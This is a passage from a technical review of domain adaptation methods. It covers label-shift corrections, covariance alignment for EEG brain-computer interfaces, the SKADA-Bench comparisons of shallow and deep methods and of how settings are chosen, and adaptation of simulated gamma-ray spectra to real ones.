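| Matching class by class | 65.4% | 71.4% |
| Matching class by class, with weights | 66.5% | 72.8% |

Matching class by class brought most of the gain. Weights added a further 1.1 points where the class proportions differed most and 1.4 points where they differed least. In theory, the benefit of the weights should grow with the difference, so these results support the theory less than Luo and Ren suggest.

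A test on Office, again with uneven source classes, compared kernels for matching distributions class by class. A linear kernel, which compares only means, gave 85.2%. A degree-2 polynomial kernel, which also compares second-order statistics, gave 86.7%. A Gaussian kernel, which compares higher-order statistics as well, also gave 86.7%, so matching more than means and covariances within each class brought no gain in this test.

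### A benchmark with shifting proportions

Standard benchmarks have similar class proportions in every domain, so they hide the problem. In *RLSbench*, Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023) tested for it on 14 datasets of images, text and tables, including tumour scans from different hospitals and satellite pictures from different years. They drew new class proportions for each target at several levels of severity, which gave 560 source-target pairs. They trained more than 30,000 models and chose all settings without using target labels.

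When class proportions changed slightly, adaptation often beat the source-only baseline. At the most severe shift in proportions, every method on images fell below that baseline except Noisy Student, which repeatedly retrains a network on its own predicted labels.

They then added two steps that work with any method:

1. Before each pass through the data, draw the same number of examples from every class. The target has no labels, so use the classifier's current guesses.
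2. After training, estimate the target's class proportions and multiply the classifier's output for each class by its share.

In the threshold example, resampling the target by the source classifier's guesses makes it nearly balanced. Standardising then puts the threshold at 0.07 instead of 0.8, which reduces the error from 31% to 3%. The second step lowers the error to about 1.3%, if the estimated proportions are right.

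The table gives average accuracies on images across all severity levels. *BN-adapt* is the method in the table closest to the corrections in this family. It replaces the mean and standard deviation of each feature inside a trained network with the target's, so it standardises each domain separately. *FixMatch* trains on the network's confident predictions for target images.

| Method | As published | With resampling | With both steps |
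|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 68.9% | – | – |
| BN-adapt | 69.7% | 70.8% | 70.9% |
| Domain-adversarial network | 70.9% | 71.6% | 71.8% |
| FixMatch | 73.4% | 73.7% | 74.1% |

The average gains are about one point because they include many targets with little or no change in proportions. Under large changes, Garg and colleagues report gains often between 2 and 10 points. At the most severe level, BN-adapt with both steps often beat all the other methods, but without the steps it could lose a lot of accuracy. On the tumour scans, BN-adapt alone raised accuracy from 77.0% to 85.7%, and adding both steps raised it to 89.3%. On the satellite pictures, BN-adapt lowered accuracy from 69.0% to 65.5%, and the two steps made almost no difference, so class proportions were not the main problem there.

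Garg and colleagues also implemented the version of CORAL that whitens each domain separately, but their results tables don't include it. BN-adapt doesn't match correlations between features, so its scores are only indirect evidence about CORAL.

Tachet des Combes and colleagues' weights did less well in the benchmark. On images, the adversarial network averaged 70.8% accuracy with the weights and 70.9% without them, and the weighted version often fell below the source-only baseline under severe changes. Part of the discrepancy may come from choosing the stopping point without target labels, which alone changed image accuracies by about 2 points. Garg and colleagues also cite evidence that weighting examples has little effect on large networks after long training, whereas resampling still works.

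On some data, correcting the class proportions helped more than any matching. In detecting toxic comments, the source-only classifier scored 86.8% and the best adaptation method scored 87.4%. Rescaling the source-only classifier's outputs by estimated class proportions gave 89.1%.

No method of estimating the class proportions was best throughout. Averaging the classifier's predictions worked better at some severities of shift, and using the confusion matrix worked better at others. Estimates were usually better when they came from an adapted classifier, except on text.

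### Classes that are missing, and proportions that keep moving

The weight w_y is undefined for a class that occurs only in the target, because its source share, the denominator, is zero. If a class occurs only in the source, its weight should be zero, but whole-domain matching will still push target examples towards it. *Partial Domain Adaptation via Importance Sampling-based Shift Correction* (2025) addresses this second case. According to the paper, using label information to match class by class can also misalign the classes.

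*Locality-aware Private Class Identification for Domain Adaptation with Extreme Label Shift* (2026) covers private classes, which exist only in the source domain or only in the target domain. Distance from the shared classes may not identify them, because the variation within a shared class can be larger than its distance from a private one. The paper's method identifies the shared classes and pairs source and target examples to avoid matching shared classes with private ones.

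*Learning Fair Domain Adaptation with Virtual Label Distribution* (2026) counts the model's guessed labels in the target after each pass through the data, then gives more weight in source training to the classes it rarely predicts. In the threshold example, this would favour the negative class, the opposite of what Tachet des Combes and colleagues' weights do. The model would be more accurate on that rare class but give fewer correct answers overall.

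All of these estimates need a batch of target data from a period when the proportions were stable. According to *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (2026), estimators of label shift typically do not cover examples that arrive one at a time while the proportions keep changing. At the start of an outbreak, for example, a clinic's estimate from its last 20 patients is noisy, and one from its last 1,000 mostly reflects the weeks before the outbreak.

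## How well does covariance matching work on brain recordings?

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, and these recordings roughly fit the assumptions of covariance matching. Each electrode measures a weighted sum of the activity of many sources in the brain, so x ≈ Az, where z is the source activity at one moment, x is the readings, and A is the *mixing matrix*. A depends on the head and the electrode positions, so it changes with a new person, or when the same person puts the cap on slightly differently. If the sources behave as before, the new readings are a linear transformation of the old ones, and the transformation is the same for every class.

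Brain-computer interfaces use EEG to control devices such as wheelchairs, and most need a calibration session with each new user. In a common design, the user imagines moving the left or right hand, which changes the strength of rhythms in different parts of the brain. A *trial* is a few seconds of EEG recorded during one imagined movement, and its label is which hand the user imagined moving. The source domain is other people's labelled trials, and the target domain is the new user's unlabelled trials.

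### Euclidean alignment and recentring

He and Wu (2018), in *Transfer Learning for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, proposed whitening each person's trials separately. A trial X is a table with one row per electrode and one column per moment, and XXᵀ is its covariance matrix, apart from a constant factor. *Euclidean alignment* averages this matrix over the person's n trials and multiplies every trial by the inverse square root of the average:

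R = (1/n) Σ XᵢXᵢᵀ  and  new Xᵢ = R^(−1/2) Xᵢ

Each person's average covariance matrix is then the identity. In CORAL, an example is one list of features and a domain has a single covariance matrix, whereas here every trial has its own covariance matrix, which contains most of the information about the label. Whitening with the person's average removes what the trials have in common and keeps the differences between them.

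With one electrode, the covariance matrix is a single variance. Suppose it is 4 when one person imagines moving the left hand and 1 for the right hand. A second person's signal is three times as strong, so the variances are 36 and 9. A cut-off of 2 separates the first person's trials but classifies all of the second person's trials as left. With equal numbers of left and right trials, the average variances are 2.5 and 22.5. Dividing each person's variances by their own average gives 1.6 and 0.4 for both people, so the same cut-off works for both.

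*Recentring*, a slightly earlier method by Zanini and colleagues, applies the same idea to the covariance matrices instead of the signals. It treats them as points in a curved space, where the distance between two matrices P₁ and P₂ is

√( Σ (ln λᵣ)² )

and the λᵣ are the eigenvalues of P₁⁻¹P₂. For one electrode this is the logarithm of the ratio of the variances, so 1 is as far from 4 as 9 is from 36. Applying the same mixing matrix to both points does not change the distance between them. The mean is the point with the smallest sum of squared distances to the others, which for single variances is the geometric mean. Here the means are 2 and 18, and recentring gives 2 and 0.5 for both people.

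### Tests on imagined movement

He and Wu used two public datasets with two imagined movements per person. They trained on all but one person, tested on that person, and repeated this for each person. With Euclidean alignment, they used a standard classifier that finds combinations of electrodes whose variance differs most between the classes. With recentring, the classifier chose the class whose mean covariance matrix was nearest to the trial's.

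| Dataset | Correction | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 people, 59 electrodes | Euclidean alignment | 59.7% | 79.8% |
| 7 people, 59 electrodes | Recentring | 54.4% | 68.1% |
| 9 people, 22 electrodes | Euclidean alignment | 67.8% | 73.5% |
| 9 people, 22 electrodes | Recentring | 57.2% | 70.9% |

These are large gains for a correction that takes well under a second. Euclidean alignment improved accuracy for 14 of the 16 people. The other two lost 1.4 and 4.2 points. He and Wu suggest that a few bad trials may have distorted the average, or that alignment made those people's classes harder to separate. Two people in the second dataset stayed at 50% and 56% accuracy after alignment, so differences in mixing were not the only obstacle.

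The design has two weaknesses, but neither seems to explain the gains. First, He and Wu calculated each person's average from the same trials they tested on. In a second experiment, they used only 4 to 40 labelled trials from the new person and tested on the rest, and alignment again helped 14 of the 16 people. Second, the first dataset mixes tasks. Two of its seven people imagined moving one hand or their feet, instead of the left or right hand, according to *Revisiting Euclidean Alignment for Transfer Learning in EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Wu, 2025). For the other five, accuracy rose from 62.1% to 81.1%, about the same gain as for the whole group.

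Wu, one of the method's inventors, repeated the test on those five people with a better classifier. Accuracy was 81.6% with no labels from the new person and 84.0% with 20 labelled trials, so the labels added little once the data were aligned.

He and Wu also tested alignment on 11 people who watched aerial photographs at five per second, about a tenth of which contained an aeroplane. Alignment raised *balanced accuracy*, which averages the accuracy on each class so that the rare class counts equally, from 64.6% to 68.8%. The class proportions were about the same for everyone, so they did not create differences between people that alignment would have wrongly treated as differences in mixing.

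### Why whitening everyone works here

Sun and colleagues rejected whitening both domains because images have far more features than examples, so the two domains may vary in different directions. EEG recordings have far more readings than electrodes. In the first dataset, each person contributed 200 trials of 300 moments each, or 60,000 readings from 59 electrodes. Successive readings are correlated, but there are still enough of them to estimate a 59 × 59 matrix, and each person's data vary in all 59 directions. Researchers often remove one direction by subtracting the average of all the electrodes from each one, but this is easy to handle. After this step, *Geodesic Optimization for Predictive Shift Adaptation on EEG data* (Mellot, Collas and colleagues, 2024) adds a small correction to the covariance matrices so that they can be inverted.

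Whitening also suits problems with many source domains. CORAL recolours the source data to match one target, so each new user would require a new classifier. After whitening, everyone's data has the same average covariance, and a classifier trained once can serve any new user. Wu plotted R^(−1/2) for five people and found the largest weights on the diagonal, which means that each whitened channel consists mainly of the electrode it replaces.

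Li, Kawanabe and Kobler (2024), in *SPDIM*, prove when recentring is exact. Any invertible mixing matrix can be written as A = QS, where Q is a rotation (or mirror image) and S is symmetric and positive definite. Suppose that the mean covariance matrix of the sources is the identity. The mean covariance matrix of the readings is then AAᵀ = QS²Qᵀ, and whitening multiplies the readings by QS⁻¹Qᵀ. Since

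QS⁻¹Qᵀ · QS = Q

the whitened readings are Qz. If Q and the class proportions are the same for everyone, the whitened data follow the same rule for everyone, however much S differs. This is a case of conditional shift that whitening corrects completely.

### Fixing the remaining rotation with a few labels

If the rotation Q differs between people, whitening cannot remove the difference, because second-order statistics don't determine the rotation. Suppose that after recentring, two electrodes have variances of 2 and 0.5 in left-hand trials and 0.5 and 2 in right-hand trials. A classifier can separate the classes by comparing the two variances. In a person whose Q differs by 45 degrees, both electrodes have a variance of 1.25 in every trial, and the classes differ only in the sign of the electrodes' covariance, so the old classifier cannot tell them apart. At 90 degrees the two classes swap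 places, so the set of covariance matrices is the same as before but every prediction is wrong.

*Riemannian Procrustes analysis*, by Rodrigues, Jutten and Congedo, uses some labelled trials from the new person to correct this. Mellot and colleagues list its three steps:

1. Recentre each domain's covariance matrices on the identity.
2. Rescale them so that their spread around the mean is the same in both domains.
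3. Rotate one domain so that its class means line up with those of the other.

Of the three steps, only the rotation needs labels, because it compares class means. According to *Source Data Selection for Brain-Computer Interfaces based on Simple Features* (2024), the data from each class match across the two datasets after all three steps. In the example, labelled trials would reveal both the 45-degree rotation and the swap.

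The rotation is hard to estimate from few trials. With two electrodes it is one angle, but with 59 it has 1,711 angles. A related method, *label alignment*, whitens each source class and recolours it with the covariance matrix of the corresponding target class, which it estimates from labelled trials. In Wu's results, with up to 20 labelled trials and the same two movements for everyone, it did much worse than Euclidean alignment because the estimates were poor.

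Labels were more useful when the source and target people imagined different movements. In one test the source people imagined moving the right hand or the feet, and the target person imagined moving the left hand or the tongue. Accuracy was 51.1% without alignment, 64.0% with Euclidean alignment and 70.0% with label alignment. Unlabelled data gave large gains in the ordinary tests, which suggests that when people wear the same cap layout, their recordings usually differ too little in rotation to stop covariance matching from working.

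### Does alignment still help deep networks?

Tests suggest that deep networks do not learn to ignore differences between people without alignment. Wu quotes a 2024 evaluation by Junqueira and colleagues, in which Euclidean alignment improved average accuracy for every network and dataset when all the people shared one network. With alignment, the networks needed 70% fewer iterations to match the accuracy of unaligned training, and were 4.3% more accurate after the same number of iterations.

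Wu's own test is less informative. On raw signals, EEGNet, a widely used network, was right 48.0% of the time with alignment and 49.3% without. Alignment alone did not help, probably because large artefacts dominate the average covariance matrix of unfiltered signals. Accuracy rose to about 66% when Wu filtered the signals to 8–30 Hz before aligning them. But Wu did not test filtering without alignment, so some or all of the gain could come from the filter.

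Li and colleagues offer better evidence, because they were testing a competing method and filtered the signals in every condition. On four datasets with 34 people in total, they trained on some people and tested on others. Alignment raised EEGNet's balanced accuracy from 60.4% to 67.1%. It also raised the accuracy of TSMNet, a network that computes covariance matrices in an inner layer, from 60.3% to 67.3%. Recentring inside TSMNet, separately for each person, did better, at 69.6%. But on the smallest dataset, with four people, both networks were already right at least 75% of the time, and Euclidean alignment slightly lowered their accuracy.

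Wu's review also lists published results for 13 kinds of EEG task, with gains of 1.8 to 28 points. The list is meant to show where the method improved accuracy and includes no losses, so it is a poor guide to how often alignment fails.

### When people differ in class proportions

Most laboratory datasets contain equal numbers of each imagined movement, but data from real use would not. Suppose the second person in the one-electrode example imagines moving the left hand five times as often as the right. The geometric mean of the variances rises from 18 to 28.6, so recentring turns 36 into 1.26 and 9 into 0.31, instead of 2 and 0.5. The natural cut-off, learned from the first person, is 1, and on a logarithmic scale the left-hand trials are only a third as far from it as with equal numbers. A little noise would put many of them on the wrong side.

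Zanini and colleagues' original version of recentring should be less vulnerable to changes in how often each movement occurs, because it takes the mean from rest periods between trials. But He and Wu found that taking the mean from the movement trials gave better average accuracy on their balanced data.

Li and colleagues' method, SPDIM, keeps ordinary recentring and adds a matrix for each target domain to undo the overcorrection. In the example, this would be a single factor of 28.6/18 = 1.59. They choose the matrix without labels by *information maximisation*, which favours predictions that are individually confident but spread across the classes. Favouring spread prevents the model from assigning everything to one class, but it also pulls the predictions towards equal class proportions, which are wrong here.

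They tested this by removing target trials until the rarest class was a fifth as common as the most common one. The table shows TSMNet's balanced accuracy on a new person or on a new session with the same person.

| Target | Class proportions | No correction | Euclidean alignment | Recentring in the network | SPDIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New person | Equal | 60.3% | 67.3% | 69.6% | – |
| New person | Uneven | 60.0% | 65.3% | 66.4% | 68.5% |
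| New session | Equal | 76.8% | 79.2% | 80.0% | – |
| New session | Uneven | 76.7% | 77.0% | 76.0% | 77.5% |

Recentring still helped between people when the classes were uneven, because the mixing differs so much from person to person, but its gain fell from 9.3 to 6.4 points. There is less to correct between sessions, and uneven classes turned recentring's gain of 3.2 points into a loss of 0.7. SPDIM recovered part of the drop in both cases, but its lead over Euclidean alignment was not statistically significant in either.

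Sleep recordings have naturally uneven classes, since people spend different shares of the night in each sleep stage. Li and colleagues used recordings from 426 people, 394 of them patients. For the patients, recentring inside the network lowered balanced accuracy from 66.3% to 64.9%, and SPDIM raised it to 69.9%. Euclidean alignment, which gained 7 points on imagined movement, changed the patients' accuracy by between −0.8 and +0.1 points across four networks.

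SPDIM beat recentring by 5 points, but its 1.2-point lead over AttnSleep, the best of the four networks designed for sleep staging, was not significant. AttnSleep scored 68.7% on the patients without any adaptation. Li and colleagues acknowledge that noise and outliers sometimes push SPDIM's matrix in the wrong direction. Still, adapting only that matrix worked much better than using information maximisation to adjust the whole network, which gave accuracy 27 points lower.

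### When sites differ in the quantity being predicted

The same problem is more severe in regression. Mellot and colleagues predicted people's ages from EEG recordings of 1,564 participants at 14 sites in nine countries. The sites used different equipment, which is a reason to recentre, but they also recruited people of different ages. Age affects the covariance matrices, so a site's mean covariance matrix partly reflects its participants' ages. Recentring every site on the identity matrix removes that information along with the effects of the equipment.

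Their method, GOPSA, recentres each site only part of the way. It replaces each covariance matrix Σ with

M^(−α/2) Σ M^(−α/2)

where M is the site's mean covariance matrix and α is between 0 (no change) and 1 (full recentring). For the source sites, it learns each α together with the regression. For a target site, it chooses the α that makes the average prediction equal the site's average age, which it has to be told.

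The table gives averages over five ways of dividing the sites into source and target. R² is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predicting the overall average age for everyone, and negative for anything worse.

| Method | Knows the target site's mean age | R² | Average error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | No | 0.21 | 12.0 |
| Recentring | No | −0.35 | 17.0 |
| Deep network, no correction | No | 0.44 | 9.1 |
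| Site's mean age for everyone | Yes | 0.36 | 9.6 |
| No recentring, predictions shifted to the site's mean age | Yes | 0.57 | 8.6 |
| GOPSA | Yes | 0.59 | 8.4 |

Recentring was worse than no correction in all five divisions. In the worst, which had three source sites, the average error rose from 11.8 to 22.5 years. Earlier work by some of the same researchers found that recentring helped regression, for instance when the task during the recording changed. So the damage depends on how much the predicted quantity differs between domains. The same pattern appeared in their simulations. Recentring corrected a shift in the signals alone but did badly as soon as the predicted quantity also shifted. The uncorrected model was perfect when only the predicted quantity shifted.

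Much of GOPSA's lead over the uncorrected model comes from knowing each site's mean age. Adding a constant to each site's predictions so that their average matches that mean achieved nearly the same R² without recentring, although GOPSA had a significantly lower average error in all five divisions. The values of α that GOPSA chose followed the sites' mean ages almost exactly, with the youngest sites recentred the most. A hospital would usually know the average age of its patients, but for many other quantities the average is as hard to obtain as the labels.

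## Do the gains hold up in later and larger tests?

Most of the results so far come from a method's inventors or their competitors, and many of the tests used target labels to choose settings. A fairer test runs every method through the same code on many kinds of data and chooses settings without target labels, since a user wouldn't have them. Lalou and colleagues built SKADA-Bench to do this. It compares 20 "shallow" methods, which correct existing features instead of training a deep network, on four simulated shifts and eight real datasets with 51 source-target pairs.

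For each pair, they held back a fifth of the data for the final test and chose the settings on the rest, repeating this with five random splits. For each dataset, they used whichever classifier (logistic regression, a support vector machine or boosted decision trees) was most accurate on source data. The source-only baseline uses the same classifier, so any difference in results comes from the correction.

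### Simulated shifts of a known type

The simulations have two features and two classes with a curved boundary. The fourth is a *subspace shift*, in which the two domains differ overall but agree after projection onto the right direction. Here the target is the source flipped across a diagonal, so projecting onto that diagonal removes the difference. The table gives the target accuracies of a support vector machine.

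| Method | Covariate shift | Label shift | Conditional shift | Subspace shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 88% | 85% | 66% | 19% |
| CORAL | 74% | 70% | 76% | 18% |
| Linear optimal transport | 73% | 73% | 76% | 18% |
| Subspace alignment | 74% | 68% | 80% | 11% |
| Transfer component analysis | 52% | 47% | 51% | 62% |
| Transfer subspace learning | 88% | 85% | 66% | 20% |
| Trained on target labels | 92% | 93% | 82% | 98% |

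CORAL and subspace alignment gained 10 and 14 points under conditional shift, where a model trained on target labels gained only 16. Under covariate and label shift, they lost 14 to 17 points. Under covariate shift, the support vector machine had already learned a rule that held in the target, and moving the source examples made that rule less accurate. The losses under label shift fit the earlier threshold example, in which aligning the means moved the boundary into the larger class.

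The size of the covariate shift problem depended on the classifier. Logistic regression scored 80% without correction and 91% when trained on target labels. Giving more weight to source examples that resemble the target gave scores between 80% and 89%, depending on the weighting method, except for one method that did much worse. Boosted trees scored 89% both without correction and when trained on target labels, so there was nothing to correct. This fits the survey example, where a flexible enough model needed no correction.

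No method in the table solves the subspace shift. Transfer component analysis (TCA) did best, at 62%, but guessing gives 50%, and TCA's accuracy varied a lot from split to split. An accuracy of 19% on two classes means that the classifier mostly swaps them, so the other methods' low scores are not due to a lack of information.

### Eight real datasets

The real data cover images, text, tables and brain recordings. Lalou and colleagues first used principal component analysis to reduce the image and text features to 50 or 100 dimensions. This avoids a problem in the early tests on network features, which had thousands of features and a few hundred examples.

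| Dataset | Source-only | CORAL | Subspace alignment | Linear optimal transport | Trained on target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office (31 kinds of object) | 65% | 65% | 65% | 66% | 89% |
| Office-Home (65 kinds of object) | 56% | 57% | 57% | 57% | 80% |
| Handwritten digits | 54% | 62% | 56% | 64% | 96% |
| Newsgroup posts | 59% | 73% | 88% | 82% | 100% |
| Amazon reviews | 70% | 70% | 67% | 70% | 73% |
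| Mushrooms (poisonous or not) | 72% | 72% | 78% | 76% | 100% |
| Phishing websites | 91% | 92% | 89% | 91% | 97% |
| Brain recordings | 55% | 62% | 53% | 61% | 64% |
| Average | 65% | 69% | 69% | 71% | 87% |

CORAL beat the source-only baseline on five datasets and equalled it on the other three. Linear optimal transport, which moves the data as little as possible while matching the covariances, beat the baseline on six and equalled it on two. Subspace alignment did better than the baseline on four and worse on three. On average, CORAL closed about a sixth of the gap between the baseline and a model trained on target labels, and linear optimal transport closed about a quarter.

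The newsgroup posts account for much of this. Without them, the average gain is 2.4 points for CORAL, 3.1 for linear optimal transport and 0.3 for subspace alignment. Projection alone probably explains part of subspace alignment's 29-point gain on the posts, since a principal component analysis of the two domains together, with no alignment, scored 77%.

Covariance matching had its best result on the brain recordings. Nine people each did two sessions, with the first as the source and the second as the target. CORAL beat the baseline for eight people and equalled it for the ninth, and its average of 62% was close to the 64% from training on target labels. This agrees with the EEG studies, where covariance matching also worked well when the class proportions were equal.

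On Office, CORAL's average gain was zero, compared with 2.5 points in the original test on network features. But subspace alignment no longer lost 10 points there. One reason may be that the features had 100 dimensions and the available settings included keeping all 100 components, which makes the method nearly identical to the baseline.

The gains also depend on the shift being corrected. Lalou and colleagues found that training on the target instead of the source raised accuracy by more than 3 points on only three of the 12 shifts between Amazon product categories, so no correction could add much on the other nine. On the mushroom dataset, where the two domains differ in stalk shape, subspace alignment lost 14 points in one direction and gained 9 in the other.

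Those two mushroom results average 70%, not the 78% in the main results. Subspace alignment on the brain recordings also has two averages, 53% in the main results and 59% in the appendix. Lalou and colleagues don't explain either difference, though both may come from different ways of choosing the settings. Whatever the cause, they are a reason not to read much into gaps of a few points between methods.

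Lalou and colleagues conclude that simple linear methods, such as CORAL, linear optimal transport and subspace alignment, are safe defaults when the type of shift is unknown. The results on real datasets support this for CORAL and linear optimal transport, which also ran quickly, but in the simulations both methods lost 12 to 15 points under covariate and label shift. The most likely explanation is that the real datasets contain few shifts as pure as the simulated ones, or that their class proportions differ less between domains.

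### Two methods that failed almost everywhere

Transfer component analysis scored 4% on Office and 2% on Office-Home, about the same as chance. It was also at or below chance on the digits, the mushrooms and the phishing websites. Transfer subspace learning did better on images, but it was below chance on the mushrooms (45%) and no better than chance on the brain recordings (26% with four classes).

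These scores are weak evidence about the methods as originally published. In other teams' tests on Office, TCA scored between 53% and 66% on average. The benchmark uses the skada library, whose version of TCA differs from the published one in the two ways described earlier. The benchmark also ran transfer subspace learning only with the Fisher option, which in the code examined earlier minimises a ratio that it should maximise. Better settings would not have fixed TCA's result, because it still scored 4% on Office when Lalou and colleagues chose its settings using target labels.

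### What target labels add to a result

Lalou and colleagues ran the whole benchmark a second time, choosing settings by accuracy on labelled target data. Nobody could do this in practice, but comparing the two runs shows how much of a published gain could come from tuning. The table gives averages over the eight real datasets. The source-only baseline is 65.3% in both columns.

| Method | Settings chosen without target labels | Settings chosen with target labels |
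|---|---|---|
| CORAL | 69.1% | 69.5% |
| Linear optimal transport | 70.9% | 72.6% |
| Subspace alignment | 69.1% | 72.6% |
| Principal components of both domains together | 66.1% | 69.5% |

When the methods are tuned with target labels, subspace alignment almost doubles its gain, from 3.9 to 7.4 points, and goes from level with CORAL to 3 points ahead. CORAL hardly changes because it has almost nothing to tune. The two methods that benefit most from target labels both require choosing a number of components, and the best number depends on which directions separate the classes in the target.

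In a more extreme case from the second simulation run, transfer subspace learning scored 86% on the subspace shift when its setting was chosen with target labels, but 20% when it was chosen with label-free scores. One of the available settings therefore mostly solved the problem, but selecting by label-free scores missed it.

In the simulations, even CORAL's only option, whether to treat the data as already centred, affected accuracy. Using target labels to choose the setting raised accuracy from 70% to 84% under label shift and from 76% to 82% under conditional shift. This is probably the same trade-off as in the kitchen example, where matching the means helps if the equipment has changed and hurts if the people have moved.

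Choosing settings on the test data inflates scores in a second way. Suppose seven subspace sizes all have a true accuracy of 60%, and someone tests each on a different set of 100 labelled target examples. Chance alone moves each score by about 5 points, so the best of the seven will look about 6.6 points better than it is. The bias is smaller if all seven use the same 100 examples, because their errors partly coincide. Lalou and colleagues avoided this bias by testing on examples not used for tuning, so the differences in the table come from the extra information, not from this bias.

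They also checked how the inventors of 17 of the methods had chosen their settings. Four of these methods, including CORAL, had nothing to tune. For five others, including transfer subspace learning, the original papers reported no tuning procedure.

### Choosing settings without target labels

Several scores are designed to rank settings using only source labels and unlabelled target data. Lalou and colleagues measured how well six of them correlate with true target accuracy, pooling the results from all methods, datasets and splits. A correlation of 1 would mean that a score ranks every result in the right order and in proportion. Accuracy on labelled validation data from the target had a correlation of 0.98.

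| Score | What it rewards | Correlation with target accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Circular validation | Recovering the source labels after adapting to the target and back | 0.71 |
| Importance weighting | Accuracy on source examples, with more weight on those that resemble the target | 0.56 |
| MixVal | Consistent predictions for mixtures of target examples | 0.34 |
| Deep embedded validation | Importance weighting on the adapted features, with a correction for noise | 0.06 or less |
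| Prediction entropy | Confident predictions on the target | 0.06 or less |
| Soft neighbourhood density | Target predictions that form dense groups | 0.06 or less |

Circular validation works in four steps:

1. Adapt the model from the source to the target, and use it to label the target examples.
2. Treat the target, with these guessed labels, as a new source.
3. Adapt a new model back to the original source, without using its labels.
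4. Compare the new model's predictions with the true source labels.

If the first adaptation mixes up the classes, the second usually can't restore them, and the circular validation score drops. But the score doesn't reflect errors that the second adaptation reverses. In Zhao and colleagues' example, subtracting each domain's mean gives every target example the wrong label. The new model learns the same rule from those labels and classifies every source example correctly, so circular validation would give this correction a perfect score even though its target accuracy is 0%.

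Importance weighting works under covariate shift but can fail under other shifts. In the half-power WiFi example, the source-only classifier and the classifier after the correction both label every source reading correctly. Both therefore have a weighted accuracy of 100% whatever the weights, although their target accuracies are 50% and 100% respectively.

Confidence-based scores have a simpler weakness. A model that confidently puts every target example in the same class gets the best possible entropy.

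Even the two best scores are noisy. Lalou and colleagues found that when either score was near 1, target accuracy could be anywhere between 50% and 100%. The correlations may also overstate how useful the scores are, because they pool easy and hard datasets. A score can correlate well with accuracy by separating easy datasets from hard ones, even if it is poor at choosing between two settings on the same dataset, which is what a user needs.

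The benchmark's main results also still use some target information. For each correction, Lalou and colleagues chose the label-free score that gave the highest average target accuracy on these same eight datasets. The chosen score was circular validation for ten of the 20 corrections, including CORAL, linear optimal transport and subspace alignment. Someone with a new dataset can use the same scores without target labels, but should expect slightly smaller gains than those in the tables.

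### Deep networks

Two earlier benchmarks had already cast doubt on the gains from matching covariances inside deep networks. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz introduced DomainBed in 2020 to test *domain generalisation*, in which a model trains on several labelled domains and sees no data from the target. In this setting, CORAL makes the training domains resemble each other. When every method had the same tuning budget, ordinary training on the pooled data did about as well as the specialised methods, and CORAL beat ordinary training by only a small margin.

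WILDS, which Koh, Sagawa and colleagues released in 2021, is a benchmark of distribution shifts that occur in real use, such as tumour scans from new hospitals and wildlife photographs from new cameras. CORAL did better than ordinary training on some WILDS datasets and worse on others. An extension the following year added unlabelled data, including data from the target domains, but most of the adaptation methods tested on it still gave no consistent gain.

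SKADA-Bench also compares Deep CORAL tuned with and without target labels, on four of the eight datasets. Because training takes a lot of compute, Lalou and colleagues used one split instead of five and left out circular validation.

| Dataset | Source-only network | Deep CORAL, tuned without target labels | Deep CORAL, tuned with target labels | Trained on target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 85% | 93% | 93% | 98% |
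| Office | 77% | 77% | 82% | 96% |
| Office-Home | 58% | 59% | 63% | 83% |
| Brain recordings | 54% | 54% | 54% | 56% |

On the two sets of object images, Deep CORAL gained 5 points when its settings were chosen with target labels and at most 1 when they were chosen without them. The gains of 2 to 3 points on Office in earlier comparisons are therefore small enough for the choice of settings to matter as much as the method. This is partly because the penalty's weight has no natural scale, and the benchmark tried nine values between 0.00001 and 1,000.

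The digits are the exception, with a gain of 8 points either way. The two domains are collections of handwritten digits that differ mainly in style.

Better features helped more than any correction. On Office, the source-only network scored 77%, while the best shallow method on pretrained features scored 66%. The shallow methods used features from an older network, so these scores don't show whether shallow or deep corrections work better. But someone who could make only one change would have gained more from a newer network than from CORAL.

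Methods that also use the network's predictions did better than Deep CORAL at recognising objects. Minimum class confusion, which penalises predictions split between classes on target images, reached 83% on Office and 66% on Office-Home without target labels. But on the brain recordings, no deep method beat the source-only network. Linear optimal transport on standard EEG features scored 61%, against 54% for the best network. The dataset has only 288 trials per session, and deep networks usually need more.

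In their review *Simulations of Common Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Algorithms for Image Classification*, Chaddad, Wu and colleagues (2025) similarly write that the older methods are better than deep networks on small datasets. In their own tests of common deep methods, the highest accuracy on Office was 91.6%, from a method that refines a transformer (a type of network that weighs all parts of its input against each other) on target images. They write that the same method dropped to 72.4% on Office-Home with limited batch sizes. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of batch size, because Office-Home has twice as many classes and is harder for every method. In SKADA-Bench, even a network trained on target labels scored 13 points lower on Office-Home than on Office.

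### From simulated to real gamma spectra

The largest recent gains for covariance matching come from identifying radioactive isotopes by the gamma rays they emit. Each isotope emits gamma rays at characteristic energies, and a detector records how many arrive at each energy. Collecting labelled spectra is expensive, so researchers train on simulated ones, but simulations don't capture the detector, background and shielding exactly. *Unsupervised domain adaptation for radioisotope identification in gamma spectroscopy* (2026) trained networks on more than a million simulated spectra and adapted them to three targets.

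Two of the targets were real measurements of 32 isotopes, taken one at a time with hand-held detectors. One target had 15,091 spectra from a lanthanum bromide detector, and the other had 10,440 from a sodium iodide detector. The third target came from a different, more detailed simulator, and its spectra mixed up to 14 of 55 isotopes. For this target, a score from 0 to 1 measures how closely the predicted mixture matches the true one.

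They compared seven adaptation methods on five network designs and trained each combination ten times. The table averages over the five designs.

| Target | Source-only | Deep CORAL | Gaussian-kernel MMD | Domain-adversarial | Trained on target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real, lanthanum bromide | 76.7% | 86.3% | 88.4% | 91.4% | 100% |
| Real, sodium iodide | 76.4% | 86.4% | 88.7% | 89.7% | 100% |
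| Second simulator (mixture score) | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.89 |

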